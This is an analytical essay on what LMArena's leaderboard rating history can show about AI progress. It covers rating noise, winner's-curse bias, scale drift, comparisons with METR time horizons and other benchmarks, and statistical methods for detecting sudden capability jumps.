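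In May 2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its leaderboard from July onwards, so that others could reproduce it. By April 2026, it promised only "a fraction of the data" in its policy. Outsiders can run the current ranking code, released as Arena-Rank, but LMArena has separated that code from the software that prepares and filters the votes. LMArena no longer maintains its older public code.

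These three records leave a gap between August 2024 and April 2025 and end before the changes of 2026, so nobody outside Arena can use them to restore Fable 5's June votes or refit the ratings without the inserted battles. The published tables still allow an indirect check. Models that have left the site receive no new votes, so if their ratings move between two tables, the cause must be a change in the rules or new information about their old opponents. If they all move by the same amount, the zero point has probably shifted, and if the gaps between them grow in proportion, the scale has stretched. This check works best when Arena applies a change all at once, so it would be less precise for the inserted battles, which Arena added over a month.

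## How much of the movement in the rating history is real progress?

The long rise in Arena's ratings is far too large to be noise, but many of the steps from one leader to the next are small enough that they could be. The trend and the volatility (the spread of the steps around the average rate) therefore need separate estimates.

### The long-run rise

Chen and colleagues calculated the average rating of the models in each month's battles. This average rose by 245 points, from 823 in May 2023 to 1,067 in August 2024, or about 16 points a month. If ties count as half a win, a model drawn from the August 2024 battles should score about 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 battles.

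The rise comes from a single fit to all the votes, so changes of anchor or formula can't have produced it. Sampling noise matters little. Even LLaMA-13B, with only 1,708 battles, has a standard error of about 8 points, and such errors largely average out over dozens of models. Scale drift could matter more. If harsher voting had stretched or shrunk every rating gap by a fifth, the rise would be wrong by 40 to 60 points, but most of it would remain.

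Dropping weak models from Arena can't by itself explain the rise in the average, because 80% of the model appearances in August 2024 were by models rated above every model on the site in May 2023, including the original GPT-4.

The frontier series, the highest rating at each date, rose more slowly because GPT-4 was already far ahead of most other models in 2023. The first three ratings below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, and the last two come from IT之家.

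| Date | Leading model | Rating | Points per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | 1,322 | – |
| February 2025 | o1 | 1,405 | 4 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 8 |
| Early September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 | 1 |
| 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 8 |

The top rating rose 205 points in three and a half years, about 5 a month. At that gap, people should prefer Carbon to the original GPT-4 about 76% of the time. Nobody can check this directly from the votes, because that version of GPT-4 last appeared in Chen and colleagues' records in June 2024, and only chains of other opponents connect it to Carbon. The 2023 rating was also presumably recalculated later, because the AI Index uses style-controlled scores and LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024.

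The rates for single rows are less reliable than the overall rate. The AI Index gives the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 1,503 in its historical chart and about 1,510 in its live leaderboard chart. That roughly 7-point difference is larger than the rise from March to September 2026, so the frontier may not have risen in those six months.

### Autumn 2026

The 20-point rise from early September to late November 2026 corresponds to a preference rate of 53%. The margin of error on the rise is about ±11 points if the errors in the two ratings are independent. The gap is similar within the November table, where Carbon is 23 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.

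A shift in the scale could produce such a rise even if models had not improved. Seven models appear in the IT之家 tables for both early September and late November, so comparing their ratings is one way to check for a shift.

| Model | September rating | November rating | Share of November votes that were new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 | 1,504 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 High | 1,505 | 1,503 | 14% |
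| Claude Fable 5.1 Max | 1,504 | 1,503 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 1,502 | 1,501 | 6% |
| Kimi K3 Max | 1,489 | 1,488 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 Max | 1,482 | 1,482 | 78% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1,480 | 1,484 | 67% |

The models' ratings fell by less than a point on average. The four models with mostly new votes also stayed within 4 points of their old ratings, so the scale near the top hardly moved. The top rating rose because Google released models that visitors liked better.

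Carbon's lead could be partly luck, since it had only 4,262 votes. But Gemini 4 Argon, with 27,193 votes, was also ahead of Claude Fable 5, by 16 points (margin of error about ±6), so most of the rise doesn't depend on Carbon.

Tests that don't use Arena votes also suggest that Carbon was a strong model. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked it first on the firm's Intelligence Index, with the best score in four of the index's nine evaluations.

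### Preference and task length

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

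At that rate, the time horizon would grow by about 60% in the eleven weeks when Arena's top rating rose 20 points. These numbers have different units, so we can't tell from them alone which measure moved faster. The period from March to September is more informative, because METR's trend implies that time horizons more than tripled while Arena's top rating rose by at most 4 points.

Two successive models show a similar contrast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In early 2026, both were among Arena's top 15 models, whose ratings spanned about 46 points, so people should have preferred the newer model in at most 57% of battles. The comparison is rough because METR had few very long tasks and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from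 5.3 to 66 hours.

Arena's mix of prompts could explain much of the difference. Suppose two models do equally well on 90% of prompts, and the newer one wins 90% of battles on the rest, which are hard. Its overall score is 54%, a lead of only 28 rating points. A large gain on hard tasks can therefore produce a small rating gain if most visitors ask for things the older model already does well.

The gap between two models can also depend heavily on the kind of work. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office-style tasks, Carbon led Argon by 126 Elo points, compared with 7 on Arena. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 69 points ahead of Carbon on AA-Briefcase but 45 points behind it on Arena.

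OpenAI had no model in the top ten of Arena's text leaderboard in either of IT之家's tables, although its GPT-6 Astra entered the front-end programming leaderboard in first place in September. In *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, Souissi (2026) also found that OpenAI's models did better in standardised tests than in human preferences. Any progress OpenAI made that autumn does not show up in the text frontier.

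METR's fast growth comes from tasks where a computer can check success, and developers can train models on such tasks more easily. METR's rate therefore doesn't measure the speed of AI progress in general, and Arena's rate can differ from it without being distorted. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

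Time horizons also have measurement problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how the results are affected by uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So on METR's scale too, the average rate is much better known than any individual AI's horizon.

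### Subtracting the noise from the steps

Each step in the frontier series is the difference between two noisy ratings:

observed step = true step + (error in new leader's rating − error in old leader's rating)

If the errors are independent of each other and of the true steps, their variances add. With σ for the standard error of each rating,

observed spread² = true spread² + 2σ²

Suppose each rating has a standard error of 6 points, roughly that of a new model with 3,000 votes. Noise alone then gives the steps between ratings a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points. If the observed standard deviation is 12, the true one is √(144 − 72), also about 8.5. Using the raw figure would overestimate volatility by 41%.

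Rating errors affect the trend much less than they affect individual steps. When ten steps are summed, each intermediate leader's error is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and only the errors of the first and last leaders remain. The total rise is uncertain by 8.5 points, and the average step by less than one point.

The correction needs many steps to be useful. If ten steps have a measured spread of 12, the underlying spread of observed steps could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 22. Subtracting the noise leaves a true spread of anywhere from zero to about 20, which fits both perfectly steady and very uneven progress. Forty steps would narrow the range for the true spread to roughly 5 to 13. These ranges assume that steps are independent and normally distributed, which is only approximately right.

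Shared opponents complicate the formula. Two successive leaders face many of the same established models. If luck has made one of those opponents look 5 points too strong, both leaders get too much credit for beating it, and part of the error cancels in the gap between them. With a correlation of ρ between the two errors, the noise term becomes

2σ² × (1 − ρ)

About ±3 points of the published intervals doesn't seem to shrink with more votes, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5. If all of that error is common to the leading models, the correlation ρ between their errors is 1.5²/6², or about 0.06, for ratings with a total standard error of 6. The noise variance then falls from 72 to 67.5, and the estimated true spread rises from 8.5 to 8.7, so treating the errors as independent would subtract slightly too much noise variance. Direct battles between the two leaders lower ρ, because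 a lucky win for one is an unlucky loss for the other, but these battles are usually a small share of each model's votes.

A model's rating errors are also correlated across successive tables. Carbon's rating was 1,526 in IT之家's mid-November table and 1,527 a week later. Arena had added almost no new votes for Carbon in that week, so both ratings contained nearly the same random error, and their closeness doesn't mean that either was accurate to within a point.

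### Why large steps tend to be followed by small ones

A lucky rating affects two steps in opposite directions. If a new leader's rating is 10 points too high, the step up to it is 10 points too large, and the step to the next leader is 10 points too small. With independent errors, the correlation between consecutive steps is

−σ² / observed spread²

In the example, the correlation is −36/144, or −0.25. It would be −0.5 if every true step were the same size. Noise can therefore produce a run of alternating large and small steps even when the pace of development hasn't changed.

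Debut ratings made progress around Gemini 4 Argon look more uneven than later ratings did. In the debut ratings that 杨 gives, Argon was 16 points above the model before it, and Carbon was 3 points above Argon. In the late November table, Argon's rating was 5 points lower, and the gaps were 14 and 7 points.

The front-end programming leaderboard has a larger example. GPT-6 Astra entered at 1,797 ±24 on 1,199 votes, 109 points above the previous leader. By late November it had 9,391 votes and its rating had fallen 33 points to 1,764. Three other models that appear in both tables fell by 9 points on average, so about 24 points of the drop were specific to Astra. Chance would typically move a rating based on so few early votes by about 12 points, so luck alone is a possible but somewhat unlikely explanation. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in November, was 27 points above Astra's debut rating but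 60 points above its later one.

With enough steps, this pattern also gives an estimate of the noise that doesn't rely on Arena's confidence intervals. The covariance of consecutive steps should be −σ², where σ is the standard error, so a covariance of −36 would imply a standard error of 6 points. The estimate would be wrong if large and small real gains tended to alternate, for example because companies rushed out minor updates after a rival's major release.

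### The highest rating is usually too high

The frontier series takes the highest of several noisy ratings at each date, so it tends to be too high. This bias, known as the winner's curse, gets stronger as the competition gets closer. A constant bias would not affect the trend, but this one has probably grown. In 2023 OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's, so noise could hardly have changed which model led. By March 2026 the best models of four companies were within 22 points of one another. If four models are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 5 points too high on average. Closer competition may therefore have added a few points to the rise since 2023, which is small compared with 205 points but not with the steps of autumn 2026.

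The bias gets worse if a chart keeps the highest debut rating so far and ignores later corrections. Suppose companies release one model a month, all equally good, and each debut rating has a standard error of 6 points. After a year, the record should be about 10 points above the true rating, and after two years about 12. The chart would rise and never fall, even though the models had not improved.

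A frontier series based on each day's current ratings can fall. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 14 points in a week while leading the front-end leaderboard, and the frontier fell with it. This kind of fall is a correction to the ratings or a change in the votes, since the previous week's top models were still on the site.

### Errors that more votes don't remove

Selection, style and scale drift can also change a rating without an equal change in ability, and collecting more votes doesn't correct for this. The effect sizes below are rough estimates from the worked examples and studies discussed earlier, and several depend on assumptions about things Arena doesn't publish.

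| Source | New model, about 3,000 votes | Established model, over 50,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting gain from testing 27 private variants | 13–28 points | 13–28 points |
| Style that Arena's adjustment doesn't cover | Perhaps up to 27 points | Perhaps up to 27 points |
| Sampling noise (standard error) | 5–6 points | 2 points |
| Luck in private tests | Up to 5 points | Under 1 point |
| A 10% change in rating gaps, for a 20-point lead | 2 points | 2 points |

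Selection and style can each matter more than sampling noise for a new model, and sampling noise is a minor concern for an established one. Scale drift is the smallest error when the two models are close together, but it can be the largest in a comparison across several years, because the same 10% change in scale would move the current leaders by about 40 points. In raw ratings, style would usually be the largest error, since doubling the length of answers could add about 46 points.

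A source of error affects the step from one leading model to the next only if it differs between the two. Selection and style effects mostly cancel if every leading company tests about 27 variants and its models write in a similar style. Otherwise, they add to the volatility. Continuing the example, suppose these effects together vary from leader to leader with a standard deviation of 5 points. They would then contribute 2 × 25, or 50, to the variance of the steps. Subtracting the 72 due to sampling noise from the original variance of 144 leaves 72, so the volatility of visitors' preferences would be about 8.5 points. Subtracting the 50 as well leaves 22, so the volatility of ability would be only about 4.7 points.

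The subtraction gives the right answer only if selection and style are unrelated to ability. They may well be related, since a company with a much better model might spend less effort tuning it for Arena.

### What others have inferred from the history

The AI Index uses Arena's rating history to measure the gap between American and Chinese models. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. The AI Index describes this as a 2.7% lead, dividing the 39-point gap by 1,464. A 39-point gap corresponds to a preference rate of about 56% for the American model, but the 2.7% isn't meaningful because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Arena could change it to 2.0% by adding 500 points to every rating, or to 8.4% by subtracting 1,000.

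The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%", and compared this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. Those earlier figures are differences in test scores, so the comparison mixes two units. The gap probably shrank, but these numbers can't show by how much.

The AI Index's claim that the leading companies have converged is better supported. The gap between the first and fourth companies was roughly 97 points in the previous year's edition and 22 in March 2026. This means the rate at which the first company's model would be preferred to the fourth's fell from 64% to 53%. Scale drift could shrink gaps by about a fifth, which is too little to explain a drop of about three-quarters.

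The top models have converged in how visitors judge their answers to ordinary chat prompts, but this doesn't show that capability is "no longer a clear differentiator", as the AI Index puts it. In November 2026 the top ten models spanned 26 points on the text leaderboard and 81 on the front-end one, where the best model should win about 61% of battles against the tenth. The AI Index warns that preferences may not match correctness, but it doesn't include that caution in its claim about capability.

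The same report describes Meta's performance as flat since early 2025, with a top rating of 1,335, and attributes this to a slowdown in competitive releases. By early September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was rated 1,499, a rise of 164 points in about six months. Meta's researchers had presumably been making progress before then, but progress appears in the rating history only when a model is added to the site. A flat stretch followed by a large jump can therefore reflect the timing of releases.

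Arena's chart of the average rating of the top five models shows a rise of nearly 500 points, while the AI Index shows a rise of 181 points for the top model alone between May 2023 and March 2026. The numbers differ partly because Arena's chart starts on the old Elo scale, and partly because it averages five models, and most of the top five in 2023 were far behind GPT-4 and had more room to catch up. A reader could easily take either number for the amount of AI progress, but a rise of nearly 500 points would imply that the newer models win about 95% of battles against the older ones, compared with about 74% for a rise of 181.

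*Arena AI Model ELO History*, an independent website, updates its data from Arena every day and draws one line for each company, following its highest-rated flagship model. The lines are a convenient record of whose models visitors preferred, but they are biased upward because they follow the highest rating. The website calls Arena "the most robust metric of actual model capability", which is hard to reconcile with the large differences between Arena and AA-Briefcase.

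Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates the pace of progress from its own Capabilities Index instead of Arena. It found that the best score on that index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The frontier ratings listed above also rose about twice as fast from February 2025 to March 2026 as from May 2023 to February 2025. This only weakly supports Epoch AI's result, because the dates differ and Arena's top rating then almost stopped rising for six months. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

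Polymarket has also offered bets on which company has the best AI model, settled by the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard. In early September 2026, Anthropic's best model was 8 points ahead of Meta's, with a margin of error of about ±11. A bet settled that week would have paid out on Anthropic even though it was unclear from the votes which company's model visitors preferred. Traders in such a market are forecasting a published score, including the effects of noise and release timing, so a sudden change in the odds isn't evidence of a sudden change in what AI can do.

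## Can the history show how often sudden jumps occur?

The number of jumps in a rating history depends heavily on how large a change must be to count as a jump. That threshold has to be set before looking at the chart, because anyone who picks it afterward can find many jumps or none.

### Points or years

The simplest way to define a sudden jump is as a rise of at least a fixed number of points. With a threshold of 25 points, for example, people prefer the new leader to the old one in at least 53.6% of battles. The top rating has risen by about 59 points a year over the long run, so 25 points is about five months of progress.

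AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures jumps in years instead. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity as

(new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

In AI Impacts' worked example, a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later it reaches 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of more than ten years moderate and one of more than a hundred years large.

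Arena could hardly register a jump equal to ten years of progress. The average model in its battles gained 16 points a month in 2023 and 2024, which would add up to about 1,900 points in ten years. A model with that lead would lose one battle in 56,000. The top rating rose more slowly, but ten years at its pace would still add about 590 points, which corresponds to a score of 97% against the old leader. Undecided votes count as half a win, so the new model could reach that score only if fewer than 7% of the battles between the two ended undecided. The recent share among leading models is closer to 24%, which would cap the lead at about 346 points even if the new model won all the decided battles.

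The ten-year standard is also very hard for a rating series to meet. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applied it to the Elo rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth more than ten years of progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events across all technologies that were clearly worth more than a century of progress, and 53 smaller or less clear ones. That list doesn't show how often jumps occur, because the researchers looked for cases where people already suspected one.

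The formula still works with a lower threshold, such as six months, and it has two advantages over a fixed number of points. First, if every rating gap shrinks by a fifth, the answer in years stays the same because the step and the earlier rate shrink together. Second, the formula accounts for the time between releases, so it gives zero if a company releases nothing for two years and then delivers two years' worth of progress.

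The weakness of this measure is that the researcher has to choose the earlier rate. Arena's top rating rose 20 points in the eleven weeks to 22 November 2026. That is a discontinuity of about seven weeks at the long-run rate, but more than two years at the rate of the previous six months, when the top rating rose by only 4 points. AI Impacts handles such cases by judgment and labels a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend.

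### False jumps from noise

If two equally good models' ratings each have a standard error of 6 points, the gap between them will exceed 17 points about 5% of the time. Forty such comparisons should produce about two jumps of that size by chance. Looking only at new leaders doesn't lower the share, because it removes the comparisons in which the newer model scored lower, and about 5% of the remaining gaps still exceed 17 points.

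If all steps were measured equally well, noise would produce a false jump in only one comparison in 300 with a threshold of 25 points. But some scores are measured much less precisely than others. In mathewhe's copy of the leaderboard for 2 April 2025, hosted on Hugging Face, Claude 3 Opus had 202,701 votes and an interval of ±2 points. A Tencent model with 2,453 votes had an interval from 14 points below its score to 8 points above it.

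Mixing precise and imprecise steps creates what statisticians call heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution with the same spread. A common measure of this is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the square of their average second power. It is 3 for a normal distribution. If the steps are pure noise, each normally distributed with its own standard error σ, then

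kurtosis = 3 × average of σ⁴ / (average of σ²)²

Suppose half the steps have a standard error of 3 points, as between two models with 27,000 votes each, and half have a standard error of 12, as between two models with about 1,700 each. The kurtosis is 3 × 10,408.5 / 76.5², or 5.3. About 1.9% of these steps would exceed 25 points, compared with 0.4% if all had the same standard error and the overall spread were unchanged. A researcher who saw the heavy tails could easily conclude that AI progress comes in bursts, although only the number of votes had changed.

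The remedy is to divide each step by its standard error before looking for unusual ones. A 25-point step is 8.3 standard errors if each model has 27,000 votes, but only 2.1 if each has 1,700.

### False jumps from rules, late entries and tuning

Dividing by the standard error doesn't help when a large step has a cause other than noise. For example, a rule change that stretched all rating gaps by 10% would lift the current leader by about 41 points in one day. If the other 39 steps in a series were ordinary noise with a spread of 8.5 points, a single such 40-point step would raise the kurtosis from 3 to above 6.

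On 12 October 2026, Arena reported that "many models have shifted" on its agent leaderboard after it changed how it scores a model's handling of command-line errors. It promised to publish recalculated scores for earlier dates, which would remove the false jump from the history.

Adding a model some time after its release has the same effect. The frontier moved up sharply when LMSYS added GPT-4 a week after the first table, but OpenAI had released the model in March, before Arena existed.

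A tuned variant can create a jump that later disappears. On 2 April 2025, Meta's highest-rated model was Llama 3.1 405B, at 1,268 points. A few days later, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for its experimental Llama 4 Maverick, a rise of 149 points, which is too large to be explained by sampling noise. In November 2026, the downloadable Maverick ranked 260th on Arena, behind both listed versions of Llama 3.1 405B, at 252nd and 255th. By that ranking, Meta's downloadable models had not improved.

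### How the ratings miss true jumps

Companies can break a large gain into small steps by releasing intermediate versions. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, it reported a 24-point rise to 1,470, which puts the May version at 1,446. The original March version scored 1,440 in early April. Neither step reaches a 25-point threshold, although they total 30 points.

The text leaderboard added six versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, between November 2025 and September 2026. If a company's models improve by 60 points in a year, one annual release produces a 60-point jump, while six evenly spaced releases produce 10-point steps, even if its research progressed in the same way in both cases.

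Developers can also keep a model private for months. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index data list 20 December 2024 as the publication date for OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date. Arena's public history could include o3 only from April, after Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken the lead.

Gains on hard tasks are also easy to miss in the overall score. Arena's Expert category contains the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. A new model that won 90% of battles on those prompts and half of the rest would lead by 382 points in the Expert category but by only 15 overall.

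Something like this may have happened with Claude Fable 5. It scored 161.0 on Epoch AI's index, 5.4 points above Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6. That gap is about as large as the gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 over the previous six months. On Arena, the two Claude models were 1 point apart in November 2026. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI tested both models at their maximum reasoning setting and its uncertainty ranges for them overlap.

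The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are another possible sudden jump. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on one capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The best models gained 0.55 units a year. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.28 and its GPT-4o scored 1.77, a difference of 0.51, or eleven months of progress at that rate. OpenAI released o1 about seven months after GPT-4o, so o1 was roughly four months ahead of the trend. Compared with the slower rate that Ho and colleagues found before April 2024, it was ten months ahead.

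In Arena's raw ratings of April 2025, o1 was 66 points above the first GPT-4o, which was released seven months earlier. The leading raw rating rose by about 118 points a year from late 2023 to early 2025, or 69 points in seven months. These two models therefore show a sudden jump on the benchmark scale but not on Arena.

Averaging can also hide a jump. Arena plots the mean score of the top five models, so if five models are level and a new one enters 40 points above them, the plotted mean rises by only 8 points.

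### Two candidates

GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) are two of the more plausible jumps in the text ratings. The table gives their raw ratings, with vote counts in brackets.

| New model | Date of table | Its rating | Earlier model | Its rating | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 December 2023 | 1,217 (7,007) | GPT-4, June version | 1,153 (11,944) | 64 |
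| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 December 2023 | 1,217 (7,007) | GPT-4, March version | 1,201 | 16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 April 2025 | 1,250 (103,760) | GPT-4, June version | 1,163 (91,628) | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 April 2025 | 1,250 (103,760) | GPT-4, March version | 1,186 (55,973) | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 April 2025 | 1,440 (5,121) | Grok 3 | 1,404 (11,601) | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 April 2025 | 1,440 (5,121) | GPT-4.5 | 1,398 (11,754) | 42 |

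Whether GPT-4 Turbo counted as a jump first depended on which version of GPT-4 it was compared with. Chiang and colleagues rated the March version higher than the June version, so a strict frontier series gives a step of 16 points, below the 25-point threshold for a jump. After the March version returned to the site and collected far more votes, its lead over the June version fell from 49 points to 23, and GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the March version grew from 16 points to 64. The margin of error on the 64-point lead is only about ±4 points.

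So visitors clearly preferred GPT-4 Turbo, and answer length and formatting don't seem to fully explain why. In November 2026, GPT-4 Turbo still ranked 23 places above the March version of GPT-4 in the style-controlled ranking.

It's less clear that the step was sudden. The AI Impacts method requires at least two earlier points to establish a trend, and Arena's history has no usable trend before GPT-4 Turbo. At the later pace of 118 points a year, we would expect a rise of about 77 points in the nearly eight months after GPT-4's release. The actual rise of 64 points counts as a jump under the fixed threshold, but it is slightly slower than that pace.

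Benchmarks don't confirm this jump either. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year after March 2023, longer than any model since. If the index counts GPT-4 Turbo as a separate model, Turbo never led it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead was too large to be noise but small when measured in years of progress. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points* (Buntz, 2025) reported the lead on the model's launch day, 25 March. A week later, the model was 36 points above the previous leader, Grok 3, with a margin of about ±10. That step would count as a jump under a 25-point threshold. At 118 points a year, 36 points is under four months of progress. Grok 3 was about a month old, so about one month of that progress was expected, and the discontinuity is a little under three months.

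Ho and colleagues include Gemini 2.5 Pro among the reasoning models that raised the frontier on their benchmark scale, which is some independent evidence of a real advance. But its Arena lead over GPT-4.5 has narrowed. With style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place on 2 April 2025, while GPT-4.5 shared second. By November 2026 they ranked 95th and 96th. The later Gemini entry has no date in its name and is probably the improved June version, which makes the narrow gap more surprising. New votes, new weights and changes in what visitors ask could all have contributed, and the published tables don't separate their effects. Grok 3 had fallen to 158th, so the gap depends heavily on which earlier model one compares with Gemini.

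A researcher could therefore defend a count of zero, one or two from these candidates alone.

### Estimating a rate from so few jumps

Even if both candidates are real and the record contains no others, they reveal little about how often jumps happen. The text ratings cover about 3.6 years. If jumps occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing exactly k of them in T years follows the Poisson distribution:

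P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

Two jumps in 3.6 years give a best estimate of 0.56 jumps a year. The 95% interval runs from the rate at which two or more jumps would have a 2.5% chance of occurring to the rate at which two or fewer would have that chance. At these limits, the expected number of jumps over the whole period (λT) is 0.24 and 7.22, which gives rates of 0.07 and 2.0 a year.

| Jumps in 3.6 years | Best estimate per year | 95% interval per year |
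|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.007 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.07 to 2.0 |

The history contains two jumps, which is consistent with rates from one every fifteen years to one every six months. Knowing the rate to within about a factor of two would require around ten jumps, which would take 18 years at the estimated rate.

These intervals assume that every jump is genuine and that none is missing. In the earlier example with unequal errors, noise alone would produce an average of 0.7 false jumps in 40 steps, with about an even chance of at least one. False jumps raise the estimated rate, while missing jumps lower it. The intervals also assume that jumps don't cluster, but they probably do, because companies copy each other's methods and several jumps could follow one discovery. Clustering would make the true uncertainty even wider.

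### A better study

A more reliable count would start by fixing the threshold for a jump, the earlier period used to calculate the rate of improvement, and the dates of measurement. Comparing the best available model at the end of each quarter, instead of at each release, would combine small updates within a quarter into one step, so the number of steps wouldn't depend on a company's release schedule.

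Arena would also need to compare all the former leaders at the same time. It could put 20 of them back on the site for a few months and fit their ratings using only votes from that period, so that every model faced the same visitors, prompts and rules. If each model had 27,000 votes, each gap would have a standard error of about 3 points. That would take around 270,000 battles, or 3% of the votes on the November 2026 leaderboard.

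Companies have shut down some of those models, so the study would also need their saved answers to a fixed set of old prompts. These should come from Arena's unpublished records, because developers may have trained new models on the published prompts. A few open models could stay in the battles permanently as references.

For the history to show how often sudden jumps occur, Arena would have to disclose how many private variants each company tested before each release, with their scores and vote counts. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) counted more than 400 models in all and more than 300 pre-release evaluations by April 2025, so selection could affect a large part of the record. Singh and colleagues have already asked for all such scores to be made public.

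Each step should then have two sizes, one with style control and one without. Arena's published history includes both versions, but someone would have to check it for gaps like the one andreferretti found.

Finally, the researchers should check whether each jump also appears in tests that don't use Arena's votes. They should keep the jumps they can't confirm, since a model can become much more pleasant to talk to without solving harder problems. Reporting confirmed and unconfirmed jumps separately would help distinguish changes in preference from changes in ability.

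Independent tests produce false alarms too. Ho and colleagues ran simulations to see whether their scale could reveal a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which is a lasting change rather than a single jump. With moderate noise, their method detected a real doubling within two to three months. But in simulations without any acceleration, it falsely reported a doubling 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. In the real data, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration from April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold. A study of jumps should likewise simulate histories with steady progress and Arena's actual vote counts, and report how many jumps it finds in them.

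Arena's other leaderboards would add data, but their records wouldn't be independent. On 18 November 2025, for example, Arena added Gemini 3 Pro to its text, image-reading and web-development leaderboards, so one advance could appear as three jumps.
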